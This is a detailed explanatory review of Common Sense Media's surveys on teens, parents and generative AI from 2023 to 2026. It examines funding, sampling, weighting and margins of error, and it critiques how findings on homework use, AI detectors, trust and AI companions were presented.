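# Common Sense Media's surveys of teens, parents and generative AI

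## Common Sense Media and the 2023 survey with Hopelab and Harvard

Common Sense Media is a nonprofit in San Francisco that reviews films, games, apps and websites for parents and campaigns for children's safety online. James P. Steyer founded it in 2003. Since 2023 it has also commissioned surveys of young people and parents about generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Polling firms survey national samples, and Common Sense Media writes up and publishes the results, often with partners.

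Common Sense Media's home page divides its work into rating, educating, advocating and research. In AI, these activities involve the same products. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot (a program that answers typed or spoken messages in conversation), appears in the group's survey questions and product ratings, and a Common Sense Media ballot measure would regulate it. Outside firms do the survey fieldwork, which gives the numbers some protection from the influence of the group's other work. But the choice of which number to put in the headline has no such protection, and alarming numbers are more useful to a group campaigning for stricter rules.

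### Who pays

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids*, the organisation runs partly like a business and gets only half of its funding from philanthropy. The AI surveys have their own donors. In its census of AI use, Common Sense Media (2026) thanked five foundations and philanthropies, including the Bezos Family Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and two private donors, Jennifer Caldwell and John H.N. Fisher, but no AI companies.

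In January 2024 Common Sense Media agreed to work with OpenAI on AI guidelines and educational material, as THE Journal reported in *Common Sense Media to Collaborate with OpenAI on AI Guidelines and Education* (2024). Two years later the two had competing California ballot measures on children and chatbots. OpenAI's version largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's added bans on what AI systems children could access, according to CalMatters (2026). They merged the measures on 9 January 2026. Common Sense Media (2026) said it wrote the joint text, which would require companies to check users' ages and would prohibit advertising aimed at children.

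Direct funding became public in May 2026, when Common Sense Media opened the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products and rates their risks to children. Common Sense Media (2026) named Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude), the OpenAI Foundation, Pinterest and a group of philanthropists as funders in the launch announcement, but gave no amounts. The Institute's budget starts at $20 million a year, according to a CNN story that KRDO carried.

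Common Sense Media promises that the Institute alone decides its standards, research and evaluations and keeps full editorial independence over what it publishes. A conflict-of-interest policy bars current employees and affiliates of funders from its board of advisors. The Institute's conduct is better evidence of its independence than these promises. In October 2026 it rated OpenAI's new teen version of ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk", and OpenAI disputed the findings, as KQED reported in *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute* (2026). That rating is hard to reconcile with a funder buying lenient treatment, but it doesn't rule out subtler influence over which questions the Institute studies.

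The Youth AI Safety Institute now also presents survey results on its research page, *We study AI's real effects*, which draws on a 2026 survey about schoolwork. The funders listed in Common Sense Media's report on that survey, *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), are still foundations and private donors.

### The May 2023 poll and its successors

A poll about ChatGPT alone preceded the surveys. The polling firm Impact Research questioned 1,181 parents of schoolchildren and 300 students aged 12 to 18 online between 28 March and 9 April 2023. Common Sense Media reported in *New Poll Finds Parents Lag Behind Kids on AI* (2023) that 58% of the students had used ChatGPT and 50% had used it for school. Only 26% of parents with children of that age knew of their own child using it for school.

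Other polls from 2023 make the student figures look too high. Less than three months after the spring poll, Impact Research itself polled students of the same ages for the Walton Family Foundation and found that half had never used ChatGPT and a quarter used it weekly (Prothero, *More Teachers Are Embracing ChatGPT. Students?*, 2023). In the spring poll, 50% had used it for school, nearly all of them at least once a week. The Pew Research Center found that 13% of teens had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 (cited in KPBS, *More teens say they're using ChatGPT for schoolwork, a new study finds*, 2025). Differences in wording and age explain part of the gap between the polls but can hardly account for a nearly fourfold difference. The knowledge gap between parents and children depends on the student figure being right. Compared with Pew's 13%, the parents' 26% would be an overestimate.

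According to the same press release, most kids were using ChatGPT without their parents' or teachers' knowledge. The claim about teachers was based on the finding that 38% of students had used it for an assignment without permission. That is a minority of all students, but about three-quarters of the 50% who had used ChatGPT for school. Using a tool without permission is also not quite the same as using it without the teacher's knowledge, and 48% of students said their teachers mostly allowed it.

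Common Sense Media also cited the poll when it announced, in *We Need Rules and Ratings to Maximize the Potential of Generative AI* (2023), that it would start rating AI programs. The poll found that 82% of parents wanted a third party to rate them.

The table below lists the main surveys. Details of the later ones come from Ipsos' *Gen AI use for parents and teens* (2024), EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025), SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) and the schoolwork report.

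| Subject and year | Fieldwork | Ages | Sample | Polling firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT poll, 2023 | 28 March–9 April 2023 | 12–18, and parents | 300 students, 1,181 parents | Impact Research |
| Survey with Hopelab, 2023 | 4 October–14 November 2023 | 14–22 | 1,274 | NORC |
| Teens and their parents, 2024 | 15 March–20 April 2024 | 13–18, and parents | 1,045 parent-teen pairs | Ipsos |
| AI companions, 2025 | 30 April–14 May 2025 | 13–17 | 1,060 | NORC |
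| Census of AI use, 2026 | 18–26 March 2026 | 9–17 | 1,204 | SSRS |
| Schoolwork, 2026 | 30 April–14 May 2026 | 13–17 | 1,017 | NORC |

In March 2026, Common Sense Media also published a survey of attitudes among American parents and children aged 12 to 17 (Common Sense Media, 2026). It published surveys of attitudes among European families in May and November.

### How NORC built the 2023 sample

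The second survey in the table began as a study of social media and mental health. Hopelab, an organisation that invests in and researches adolescents' mental well-being, designed it with Common Sense Media and paid for the fieldwork. The survey included a few questions on generative AI. The Center for Digital Thriving, a research centre at Harvard's Graduate School of Education, wrote up the answers with Hopelab and Common Sense Media, and added a question from a separate survey. Their report, *Teen and Young Adult Perspectives on Generative AI*, appeared in June 2024 and was funded by the McGovern Foundation, Caldwell and Fisher.

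NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, collected the data. Madden, Calvin and Hasse (2024) describe the method in *A Double-Edged Sword*, the main report on the same survey. NORC started with its probability panel, a standing group of respondents recruited from randomly drawn American households, each with a known chance of selection. The panel provided 517 teens aged 14 to 17, who took part with their parents' permission, and 441 young adults aged 18 to 22.

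A random sample of that size contains too few Black, Latinx (Latino or Latina) or LGBTQ+ respondents to analyse each group separately, so NORC took oversamples, or extra respondents from these groups. Some came from opt-in panels, whose members volunteer for surveys and have an unknown chance of selection. The company Dynata supplied 316 of these opt-in respondents. The full sample of 1,274 included 346 Black, 375 Latinx and 251 LGBTQ+ respondents.

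All 316 volunteers were aged 18 to 22. They make up about 42% of the young adults and none of the teens, so any difference between the two age groups could partly reflect how respondents were found.

Oversampling distorts the overall results unless researchers weight the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population. NORC weighted the answers by age, gender, race and ethnicity, education and region, and for young adults by LGBTQ+ identity as well. It also used a statistical model to bring the volunteers' answers closer to those expected of the population.

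Weighting makes a survey less precise. For a simple random sample, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the percentage written as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, where a sample of 1,274 gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,274) = 0.027, or ±2.7 percentage points. NORC reported ±5.9 percentage points, which corresponds to an n of about 276 in the same formula. For a result near 50%, the weighted survey of 1,274 people is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 276.

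Unequal weights reduce a survey's effective sample size. Suppose 100 people answer, and 50 of them have a weight of 1.8 while the other 50 have a weight of 0.2. The first 50 then account for 90% of the weighted total. Statisticians calculate the effective sample size by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which here is 10,000/164, or about 61 respondents. In the NORC survey, the ratio of actual to effective respondents, known as the design effect, is about 4.6.

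Comparing the margins of error of different polls can therefore be misleading. Impact Research reported ±5.7 points for its 300 students, which is what the simple formula gives for n = 300 with no allowance for weighting. The poll of 300 appears slightly more precise than the survey of 1,274 because the two firms included different things in their margins.

Even the ±5.9 margin covers only chance in drawing the sample. Most of the people NORC approached never reached the questionnaire. For the teen survey, 20.7% of invited households had joined the panel, 79.1% of those had stayed, 30.4% of parents answered the screening questions, and 51.8% of eligible teens finished. Multiplying these gives a response rate of 2.6%. The rate for young adults was 4.3%. Such rates are ordinary for panels of this kind, and weighting corrects for nonresponse to the extent that the people who are missing resemble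 respondents of the same age, race and schooling. If teens who like technology were also more willing to answer web surveys, weighting on those traits would not remove the bias. A margin of sampling error does not strictly apply to the volunteers, because the formula assumes a known chance of selection.

### What the young people answered

Before the first AI question, respondents read a definition of generative AI that gave ChatGPT, Snapchat's My AI and Photoshop's AI tools as examples. Of the respondents, 51% had used such tools at some point, 41% never had, and 8% did not know what the tools were. With the margin of error, the share of users is between about 45% and 57%, so users may not have been a majority.

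Most use was light. Only 4% used generative AI daily or almost daily, and 11% used it once or twice a week. Another 17%, a third of the 51% who had ever used it, had tried it only once or twice. Later surveys recorded far more use than this one did in autumn 2023.

The 8% probably understates how many people had not heard of the tools. NORC asked why people didn't use AI only if they had never used it and had not said they were unaware of the tools. Even so, 20% of these 510 people answered that they hadn't known such tools existed. The 510 were 41% of the sample, so this adds another 8% of the whole sample. Some of them may have learned of the tools from the definition shown on the screen a minute earlier.

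Other reasons for not using AI included not thinking it would help (34%), associating it with cheating or stealing other people's work (24%), not knowing how to use it (23%), worrying about privacy (22%) and lacking access (10%). Respondents could choose more than one reason.

Users could tick several purposes too. The table gives the shares among people who had ever used generative AI, in percent.

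| Purpose | All users (632) | Black (158) | Latinx (190) | White (225) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | 53 | 72 | 54 | 41 |
| Brainstorming | 51 | 68 | 51 | 42 |
| Schoolwork | 46 | 62 | 48 | 40 |
| Pictures or images | 31 | 51 | 39 | 24 |
| Sounds or music | 16 | 42 | 27 | 7 |
| Writing code | 15 | 31 | 18 | 8 |

The 46% applies only to users, who made up 51% of respondents, so about 23% of all respondents were using generative AI for schoolwork. That is between Pew's 13% and Impact Research's 50%, but NORC's respondents were as old as 22 and many had left school.

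Black, Latinx and white young people were about equally likely to have used generative AI (48%, 51% and 50%). But 22% of Black and 18% of Latinx respondents used it at least weekly, compared with 10% of white respondents. Yet Black respondents were also the most likely not to know what the tools were (15%, compared with 5% of white respondents).

For getting information, the gap is 72% against 41%. If the survey's overall design effect applied within each group, the margins of error would be about ±15 and ±14 points, and the margin on the difference about ±20. The 31-point gap is well above that, and the true margins are probably narrower, because much of the weighting corrects the balance between groups. Smaller differences are less reliable. The researchers reported those that passed the usual 5% threshold, and across dozens of comparisons a few will pass by chance. The survey also can't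 separate the effects of race and income, because Madden and colleagues could not measure household income consistently in an age group that includes schoolchildren, college students and people supporting families of their own.

LGBTQ+ respondents were more sceptical of generative AI than cisgender and straight respondents. Among those who had never used it, 34% of LGBTQ+ respondents gave inaccuracy or bias as a reason, compared with 14% of cisgender and straight respondents, and 36% cited cheating, compared with 22%. Over the next ten years, 28% of LGBTQ+ respondents expected mostly negative effects on their own lives, compared with 17% of the others. The reports give different sizes for the LGBTQ+ group, with 251 respondents in the methods section of the main report and 154 in a chart in the AI report. Weighting may account for the difference.

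Of all respondents, 41% expected both good and bad effects, 19% mostly bad, 16% mostly good and 8% neither, while 16% had no opinion. The gap between "mostly bad" and "mostly good" is well within the margin of error, so opinion leaned neither way. The report gives the 41% as a share of those who had heard of generative AI, but according to the questionnaire, everyone was asked. Respondents who expected some good wrote about faster schoolwork and new ways to be creative, while those who expected some harm wrote about lost jobs, stolen art, faked images and AI "taking over".

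### What teens wanted adults to know

In October and November 2023, the polling firm SSRS conducted a separate survey of 1,545 teens aged 13 to 17, mostly about pressure, burnout and social media. It reached the teens through their parents, using its own panel and opt-in panels. SSRS also asked them to name, in their own words, one thing adults should know about how teens use AI.

Many replies were about school. Some teens wrote that cheating was routine, while others objected that they used AI to outline a paper or to have something explained. Some asked it questions they were afraid to ask their parents, such as questions about dating. Others described company and comfort. "That robot makes me feel important," one girl wrote. Teens also mentioned writing song lyrics and retouching photos of themselves, as well as darker uses, including fake images for bullying, sexual uses, and cloning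 a parent's voice to give permission. Several teens asked adults to learn how the tools worked, and a few asked for supervision.

The researchers warned in a footnote that these themes came from some teens and did not indicate prevalence. The form of the question explains why. Each teen named one thing, so a teen who wrote about homework may also have confided in a chatbot but had no room to mention it. The question was about teens in general, so a reply about cheating may describe the writer, a friend or a rumour. The introduction to the question also mentioned Snapchat's My AI, a chatbot inside a messaging app, which could have led respondents to think of conversation. Counting the replies would measure what came to mind first. The replies can still reveal uses that a researcher had not thought to list.

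The original report refers to "some teens" treating AI as a conversation partner, but Hopelab wrote "many" in its own summary. No figure in either survey supports "many". NORC's list of purposes ranged from schoolwork to writing code but had no option for company or emotional support. Anyone who used AI that way could only choose "something else", which 8% of users did. Common Sense Media did not publish a survey devoted to AI companionship until 2025.

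## The 2024 survey of teens and their parents

Common Sense Media had added AI questions to a study of social media in autumn 2023. In 2024 it ran a long survey devoted to generative AI and hired the polling firm Ipsos to question a teenager and a parent in each family. Madden, Calvin and colleagues reported the results that September in *The Dawn of the AI Era* (2024). Foundations and private donors again provided the funding. Common Sense Media published the teens' answers about trust in technology companies separately in 2025.

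Ipsos interviewed 1,045 parent-teen pairs online, in English or Spanish, from 15 March to 20 April 2024. The teens were 13 to 18 years old, and the 18-year-olds were all still in high school. Ipsos recruited the parents first, mostly from its own probability panel, and questioned a teen only with the parent's permission. It oversampled Black and Latino families to reach 250 Black and 300 Latino pairs, together more than half of the sample. Ipsos took 117 respondents from opt-in panels, partly to find enough of these families.

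Ipsos gives a margin of error of ±3.6 points for teens and ±3.1 for parents. A simple random sample of 1,045 people would have a margin of ±3.0. The teens' margin matches that of a simple random sample of about 740, so weighting reduced precision far less in this survey than in NORC's. The parents' margin matches that of a sample of about 1,000, which leaves almost no allowance for weighting. It is probably too narrow, because Ipsos had to weight the Black and Latino families down to their share of the population. The methods section includes no response rate.

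### Four kinds of tool

Ipsos asked teens and parents how often, if ever, they had used each of four kinds of generative AI. The table shows the report's examples of each kind and the percentage who had ever used it.

| Kind of tool | Examples | Teens | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines with AI-generated results | Bing, Google SGE, Brave Summarizer | 56 | 55 |
| Chatbots and text generators | ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Snap's My AI | 51 | 38 |
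| Image generators | DALL-E, Photoshop AI, Bing Image Creator | 34 | 26 |
| Video generators | Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Google VideoPoet | 22 | 15 |

70% of teens had used at least one kind of generative AI tool. That total includes AI search, so a teen who typed a question into Bing and got an AI-written summary could count as a user, even without wanting the summary. Without search, the share would be between 51% and 70%. Search was also the kind teens used most often, with 20% using it daily, compared with 11% for chatbots.

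The 22% figure for video is doubtful. In spring 2024, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion were known for still images and Google had not released VideoPoet to the public, so some of these teens had probably made pictures rather than videos.

NORC had found 51% of young people using generative AI a few months earlier, but the difference between that figure and 70% does not reliably measure growth. NORC's respondents were older on average and answered a single question that named ChatGPT as its example. The later survey listed four kinds of tool, which reminds people of tools they might not otherwise count.

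Teens of different ages, sexes and racial groups were about equally likely to have used a generative AI tool. Teens with a college-educated parent were somewhat more likely to have used one than other teens (74% compared with 66%). As in 2023, racial groups differed more in how much young people used AI. In 2024, 18% of Black teens used chatbots daily, compared with 16% of Latino teens and 8% of white teens.

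### Homework, with and without permission

Ipsos then gave the 763 teens who had used generative AI a list of 14 purposes. The second column of figures below shows the shares of all teens, calculated by multiplying each share in the first column by 0.70.

| Purpose | % of users | % of all teens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Help with homework | 53 | 37 |
| Relieving boredom | 42 | 29 |
| Translating | 41 | 29 |
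| Brainstorming | 38 | 27 |
| Writing a document or email | 35 | 25 |
| Creating an image or video | 33 | 23 |
| Summarising information | 33 | 23 |
| Making a joke or teasing someone | 19 | 13 |
| Advice on a personal issue | 18 | 13 |
| Planning an activity | 16 | 11 |
| Company | 15 | 11 |
| Health advice | 14 | 10 |
| New content from a person's voice or image | 12 | 8 |
| Writing code or creating an app | 12 | 8 |

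The press release, Common Sense Media's *New Report Shows Students Are Embracing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), attributes the 53% for homework to "teens", though the figure covers only those who had used generative AI. Madden and colleagues also write "all teens" in places where the percentage is of users. A separate question put to the whole sample found that 40% of all teens had used generative AI for school assignments. That is close to the 37% obtained by converting the 53% to a share of all teens, so the 53% and the 40% describe much the same behaviour, the first among users and the second among all teens.

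The list also included using AI for company, which NORC's list did not. About one in ten teens had done this. Among teens who used AI, 26% of Black teens, 18% of Latino teens and 11% of white teens had used it for company.

Ipsos reminded the teens who had used AI for school that their answers were confidential, then asked about the last time they had done so. On that assignment, 41% had the teacher's permission, 46% did not, and 12% were unsure. Only 452 teens answered this question, so the five-point difference is well within sampling error. About 16% of all teens surveyed had permission the last time they used AI for school, and about 18% did not.

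Only 7% of teens said their teachers mostly allowed AI, while 42% said their teachers mostly did not, 27% said their teachers had not mentioned it, and 23% were unsure. But 16% had permission the last time they used it for school, so some teachers who had no general rule, or who mostly barred AI, evidently allowed it for particular tasks.

### What parents knew

Each parent answered alongside a child, so Madden and colleagues could compare what parents believed with what the teens reported. Among the parents of the 763 teens who had used generative AI, 37% thought their child had used it, 23% thought not, and 39% were not sure. Madden and colleagues described most parents as "in the dark", and Axios covered the finding under the headline *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop*.

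More parents of teens who had used AI were unsure whether their child had used it than wrongly said no. Across the whole sample, 28% of parents said yes, 31% said no and 40% were not sure. Of the 70% of parents whose child had used AI, 37% said yes and 23% said no, which is about 26% and 16% of all parents. Roughly nine in ten parents who said yes were therefore right, while about half of those who said no were wrong.

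Some parents seem to have guessed from general impressions whether their child had used generative AI. Among parents of boys, 33% thought their child had used it, compared with 24% of parents of girls, though boys and girls were equally likely to have done so. Parents of older teens were also more likely than parents of younger teens to think their child had used it, though actual use did not differ in the same way.

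The wording of the questions may have widened the gap. Teens responded to a list of tools, but parents were asked only whether, as far as they knew, their child had ever used generative AI, with no tools named. A parent who had seen their child use Bing or Snapchat's My AI could have answered no without realizing that these counted. Parents also answered the four-part question about their own use, which would have shown them what the term covered if it came first. The report prints questions under its charts but does not include the full questionnaire, so the order is unclear.

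By a rough calculation, the question's wording could account for nearly half of the gap between teens' use and parents' "yes" answers, but hardly for all of it. If parents took "generative AI" to mean only chatbots, the gap would shrink from 42 points (70% and 28%) to 23 points (51% and 28%). Even if every parent who correctly said yes had a child who used chatbots, only 26% of all families would have had an aware parent, out of the 51% with a teen who used chatbots. About half of the parents of chatbot users would still not have known. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked teens and parents about the same named chatbots in autumn 2025, the gap was 13 points, though by then parents had had another year and a half to get to know AI.

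Common Sense Media (2024) wrote on the report's web page that most parents weren't aware of their teens using generative AI. That is true of parents whose teens used it, but not of all parents. About 43% of all parents had a teen who used AI and either didn't think their teen had used it or were unsure.

Nearly half of parents (49%) had never talked with their child about generative AI, and 45% had. College-educated parents were more likely to have talked about it (52% compared with 37%).

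### School rules and parents' worries

The press release described most adults in teens' lives, "from parents to teachers", as out of the loop. Ipsos did not survey teachers, and all the evidence about schools comes from families.

Of the teens, 35% said their school had rules on generative AI, 27% said it had none, and 37% were not sure. Common Sense Media combined the last two groups and said that about six in ten reported no rules or didn't know of any. An unsure teen may well attend a school with rules, so the answers are good evidence that many students didn't know of a policy but weaker evidence that schools lacked one. Parents were less sure than teens, with 16% saying there were rules, 24% saying there were none, and 60% unsure. Madden and colleagues conclude that Black families were more likely to report rules at school, but the racial difference they give for teens is that Black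 teens were more likely than Latino teens to report having none (34% compared with 22%).

Most parents (83%) said the school had told them nothing about generative AI. Another 10% had heard how teachers would use it in class, and 4% had heard about a ban. Among parents whose own teen said the school had rules, 66% had still heard nothing, compared with 91% of those whose teen said it had none. Some parents may have missed or forgotten a message, but it is unlikely that two-thirds of them did.

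Ipsos also asked parents whether AI would mostly improve, harm or not change their child's skills. Of the parents, 56% expected AI to harm critical thinking, 51% writing, 47% generating ideas and 43% research. These are forecasts, and nobody measured the teens' skills. More teens than parents expected AI to help the teens' learning at school (44% compared with 26%).

Only 35% of parents of Black teens expected generative AI to harm critical thinking, compared with 57% of parents of Latino teens and 61% of parents of white teens. For writing, the figures were 28%, 51% and 57%.

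College-educated parents were more likely than other parents to expect AI to harm critical thinking (67% compared with 52%) and writing (61% compared with 47%). But they were also more likely to think AI would help their child's learning at school (32% compared with 20%) and that students needed AI skills for their careers (63% compared with 44%).

### Schoolwork wrongly flagged as AI

Twenty percent of Black teens said a teacher had wrongly flagged their schoolwork as AI-made, compared with 10% of Latino teens and 7% of white teens.

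Ipsos probably put the question about wrongly flagged work to every teen except those whose teachers had never mentioned AI. Madden and colleagues describe the overall figure of 10% as a share of all teens, but the note under their chart gives a base of 771 teens whose teachers mostly allowed or mostly did not allow AI. Only 49% of the sample, or about 510 teens, put their teachers in one of those two groups. Adding the teens who were unsure what their teachers allowed brings the number to about 750, close to the stated base. If none of the teens left out had had work wrongly flagged, the true share of all teens would be about 7%.

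The racial difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If three-quarters of the 250 Black teens were asked the question, the 20% represents fewer than 40 people, with a margin of error of about ±6 points before accounting for weighting. Even the bottom of that range is double the figure for white teens.

Other kinds of error are harder to exclude. Nobody examined the schoolwork, and a teen who used AI to tidy up an essay may think a flag was wrong when the teacher thinks it was right. Such disputes could be more common among Black teens, because 27% of them said a teacher had asked them to put their writing into an AI tool for editing or organising, compared with 13% of Latino and 11% of white teens. Ipsos also used opt-in respondents to increase the representation of racial and ethnic groups, and careless answers from even a few of them would affect a result that depends on fewer than 40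 people.

Klein (2024), in *Black Students Are More Likely to Be Falsely Accused*, treated the flags as accusations, but the published question does not cover what teachers did after a flag, including whether they punished the student.

The link between wrong flags and detection software is even less certain. About 70% of the teens whose work was wrongly flagged said teachers had submitted their writing to a detector, and 27% said teachers had not. (Klein's figure of 79% must be a slip, since the total would exceed 100%.) Only 29% of all the teens asked said teachers had submitted their writing. Wrong flags and detector use were therefore associated, but the flagged essay may not have been the one submitted. Madden and colleagues report that teachers checked older teens' writing more often than younger teens', but they do not report a difference by race.

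They suggested that detection software and teachers' use of it "may be" worsening racial disparities in school discipline. Amanda Lenhart, Common Sense Media's head of research, talked to Klein about bias in both AI and teachers. The technology site Computing was less cautious, reporting in *Black students more likely to be accused of using AI at school* that the study had found racial bias in the detectors, although the study had not tested any.

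Other researchers have tested whether AI detectors are biased against some groups of students. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, ran 16 detectors on about 41,700 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Most of the detectors were less likely to mistake Black students' essays for AI than other students' essays, but more likely to misjudge essays by students learning English. Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, found little difference by race when four detectors judged school essays, but worse results on short texts in African American English. One detector, Desklib, recognised 20% of these texts as human writing, compared with 35% of texts in standard American English.

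Neither team tested Turnitin's detector, which many schools use, and software could still harm Black students who write in dialect. But on ordinary essays, the tested detectors do not produce the pattern that the teens reported. The known bias against English learners, the subject of the one brief on detectors that Madden and colleagues cite, does not produce it either. If that bias explained the survey result, Latino teens should have reported the most wrongful flags, since they are far more likely than Black teens to be learning English, but their rate was half that of Black teens.

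Teachers' judgement, or the heavier use of AI in Black teens' classes, seems a more plausible explanation, though nobody has tested either yet. The finding prompted Taylor McGee of Christopher Newport University to plan a two-year study of how teachers identify AI-written work and whether implicit bias affects their judgement, as Hashemzadeh describes in *Why are Black students more likely to be falsely accused*.

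### Lessons about AI

Thirty-seven percent of teens had had a class discussion or lesson about generative AI, and 53% had not. The two groups differed on most questions of opinion. Teens who had had lessons were more likely to agree that AI could help students brainstorm (84% vs. 65%) and give them an advantage in future jobs (76% vs. 56%). They were also more likely to agree that students could use it to cheat (87% vs. 73%) and might share personal information with it (76% vs. 62%). Among teens who used AI for school, 55% of those with lessons checked its output against other sources, compared with 43% of those without.

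Madden and colleagues conclude that talking about AI in school "makes a difference" to how young people think about it. This goes too far because, as their limitations section acknowledges, the report "does not aim to establish causality". Teens who were already interested in AI may remember a lesson that their classmates forgot, and schools that teach about AI may differ from other schools in many ways. Teens whose parents had used generative AI were also more likely to check its output (53% compared with 36%), a larger difference than the one associated with lessons. The published comparisons do not adjust for any of these factors.

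The teens with lessons seemed less well informed on one point, as 17% of them disagreed that AI could give students inaccurate content, compared with 10% of the others. Madden and colleagues report this but still conclude that familiarity contributes to "a more robust understanding" of AI's benefits and drawbacks. The content of the lessons may partly explain this difference. Only 11% of the 771 teens who answered questions about their teachers' use of AI said a teacher had asked them to look for false information, bias or stereotypes in what AI produced.

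## The 2025 reports on trust and AI companions

In 2025 Common Sense Media published a brief on teens' trust in technology and a survey about AI companions, which are AI systems that people use for personal conversation or a relationship. Only the companion survey had new data. The January brief, *Teens, Trust, and Technology in the Age of AI*, reported answers that Ipsos had collected for the 2024 survey of teens and their parents.

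The brief's methodology matches that survey. According to EMARKETER's *Teens Report Low Levels of Trust in Tech Companies' Priorities* (2025), the brief drew on 1,045 parent-teen pairs surveyed between March and May 2024. Madden and colleagues describe their survey the same way in summary, although their full account gives 20 April as the end of fieldwork. Both publications also report that 39% of teens who had used AI for schoolwork had noticed a problem or inaccuracy in its output.

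The brief came out on 29 January 2025, more than nine months after the last survey answers were collected. Madden and colleagues had already written in September 2024 that the tools had "changed dramatically" since the fieldwork. Google, for example, had begun adding AI summaries to its ordinary search results.

### Trust in technology companies

Ipsos asked teens how much they trusted major technology companies in several respects. The table shows the percentages who had little or no trust, as reported in Common Sense Media's *Research Reveals Teens' Distrust In Tech Companies and AI-Generated Content* (2025).

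| Trust companies to | Little or no trust (% of teens) |
|---|---|
| Care about teens' well-being | 64 |
| Put safety before profits | 62 |
| Make ethical and responsible design decisions | 53 |
| Keep personal information secure | 52 |
| Be inclusive and fair to different users | 51 |
| Make responsible decisions about AI | 47 |

AI drew the least distrust of the six. The psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who discussed the brief in her newsletter, reports that 47% trusted companies "a little" or "not at all" to make responsible decisions about AI, while 39% trusted them "some" or "a great deal". The survey's margin of error of ±3.6 points implies a margin of about ±7 points on that 8-point gap, so distrust was narrowly ahead.

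The press release states that 64% of teens "say tech companies cannot be trusted" to care about their well-being. If that question had the same answer options as the one on AI, this wording is too strong, because the 64% would include teens who trusted companies a little. The companies included Google, Apple, Meta, TikTok and Microsoft, according to the CNN journalist Liam Reilly in *American teens are increasingly misled by fake content online, report shows*. Teens know these companies mostly through phones, search and social media, so their answers may have had little to do with chatbots.

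### Fake content, with or without AI

Gallagher (2025) reports in *Teens Have Been Misled by AI-Generated Content* that 35% of teens said fake content online had misled them, 22% had shared something they later learned was fake, 28% had wondered whether they were talking to a chatbot or a human, and 41% had seen images or videos that were real but misleading. In *What this teenager wants you to know about the damaging effects*, an essay for CNN, Mary Ruskell gives higher figures of 46% for being misled and 54% for misleading images. Her 46% includes teens who only suspected they had been misled, and her 54% probably also includes suspected cases.

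These figures count only the deceptions that teens noticed. Robbie Torney, who ran Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Prothero (2025), in *Teens Need More AI Literacy as Fake Content Becomes Harder to Detect*, that he thought the number who had seen misleading images was "pretty low". Among teens who had used AI for schoolwork, 39% had found inaccuracies in its output, but this figure also counts only the errors they noticed. Another 25% were not sure whether they had come across any, and only 49% had ever checked the output against other sources.

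Reilly wrote that a growing number of teens were being misled by AI-generated photos, videos and other content. The survey doesn't show that the number was growing or that the content was AI-generated. Ipsos asked the questions in a single round, and Reilly cites no earlier figure to compare with the 35%. Common Sense Media's page on the brief refers to "fake content online", which could equally mean a staged video, a doctored photograph or an invented news story. Gallagher also describes the fake content as AI-generated in her headline, but not in her list of findings. Reilly discussed the results alongside Meta's retreat from professional fact-checking and the sudden success of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, but both came months after the teens had answered.

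Other accounts describe a loss of trust. Ruskell wrote that teens "increasingly" distrust online content, and Gallagher saw an "erosion" of trust. TechSpot suggested that young people might no longer be the most eager adopters of new technology, though 70% of the teens surveyed had already used generative AI. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, called on the industry to "rebuild trust", which implies that teens once had more of it. To show a decline, researchers would have to ask comparable teens the same questions at two different times. Even then, if more teens said fake content had misled them, it could be because there were more fakes or because teens had become better at spotting them. Common Sense Media presented its 2026 census as the starting point for tracking AI use over time.

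The brief's best evidence of change is teens' own accounts. According to Ruskell, more than 70% of teens who had experienced deceptive images or videos said it had changed how they viewed the accuracy of content. But this figure leaves out teens who had noticed no deception, and those who changed their view may have become more careful, such as by checking a picture before believing it, without losing trust in everything online.

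Of the teens surveyed, 35% expected generative AI to make it harder to trust the accuracy of online information, 22% expected it to make this easier, and 24% expected no change.

Support for safeguards was much broader. Nesi reports that 74% wanted visible warnings that AI output could be harmful, biased or wrong, 73% wanted labels or watermarks on AI-generated content, and 61% wanted AI companies to pay the creators whose work they train on. The teens had rated the importance of proposals on a list, without having to weigh them against cost or convenience. This takes far less commitment than "actively advocating" for such measures, as Common Sense Media described it.

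### The survey of AI companions

In July 2025 Common Sense Media published *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a report on teens and AI companions. NORC surveyed 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May. It drew 719 of them from its probability panel, with a response rate of 10.3%, and the other 341 came from Prodege's opt-in panel. NORC adjusted the weights of the volunteers' answers to reduce bias, but the report doesn't give separate results for the two groups, so readers can't check whether the volunteers used companions more than the other teens. The margin of error is ±4.2 points, about what a simple random sample of 540 would give.

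Of all the teens, 72% had used an AI companion at least once, and 52% used one at least a few times a month. That 52% includes the 13% of all teens who used one daily and the 21% who used one a few times a week.

A third of all teens (33%) said they used companions for social interaction or relationships, including conversation practice (18%), emotional or mental health support (12%), role-play (12%), friendship (9%) and romance or flirting (8%). More teens (46%) described companions as a tool or program. Robb and Mann call the 46% a majority, but it is less than half. Respondents could choose both kinds of answer.

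Users could choose up to three reasons for using companions, and they most often chose entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Smaller shares wanted advice (18%), valued having someone always available to talk to (17%) or liked not being judged (14%). Only 6% said a companion helped them feel less lonely.

NORC asked some of the remaining questions of all respondents and the rest only of the 758 teens who had used a companion. The last column below multiplies the users' percentages by 0.72 to give shares of all teens.

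| Finding | Base | % of base | % of all teens (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust companions' information or advice quite a bit or completely | All teens | 23 | 23 |
| Find the conversations as satisfying as those with friends, or more so | All teens | 31 | 31 |
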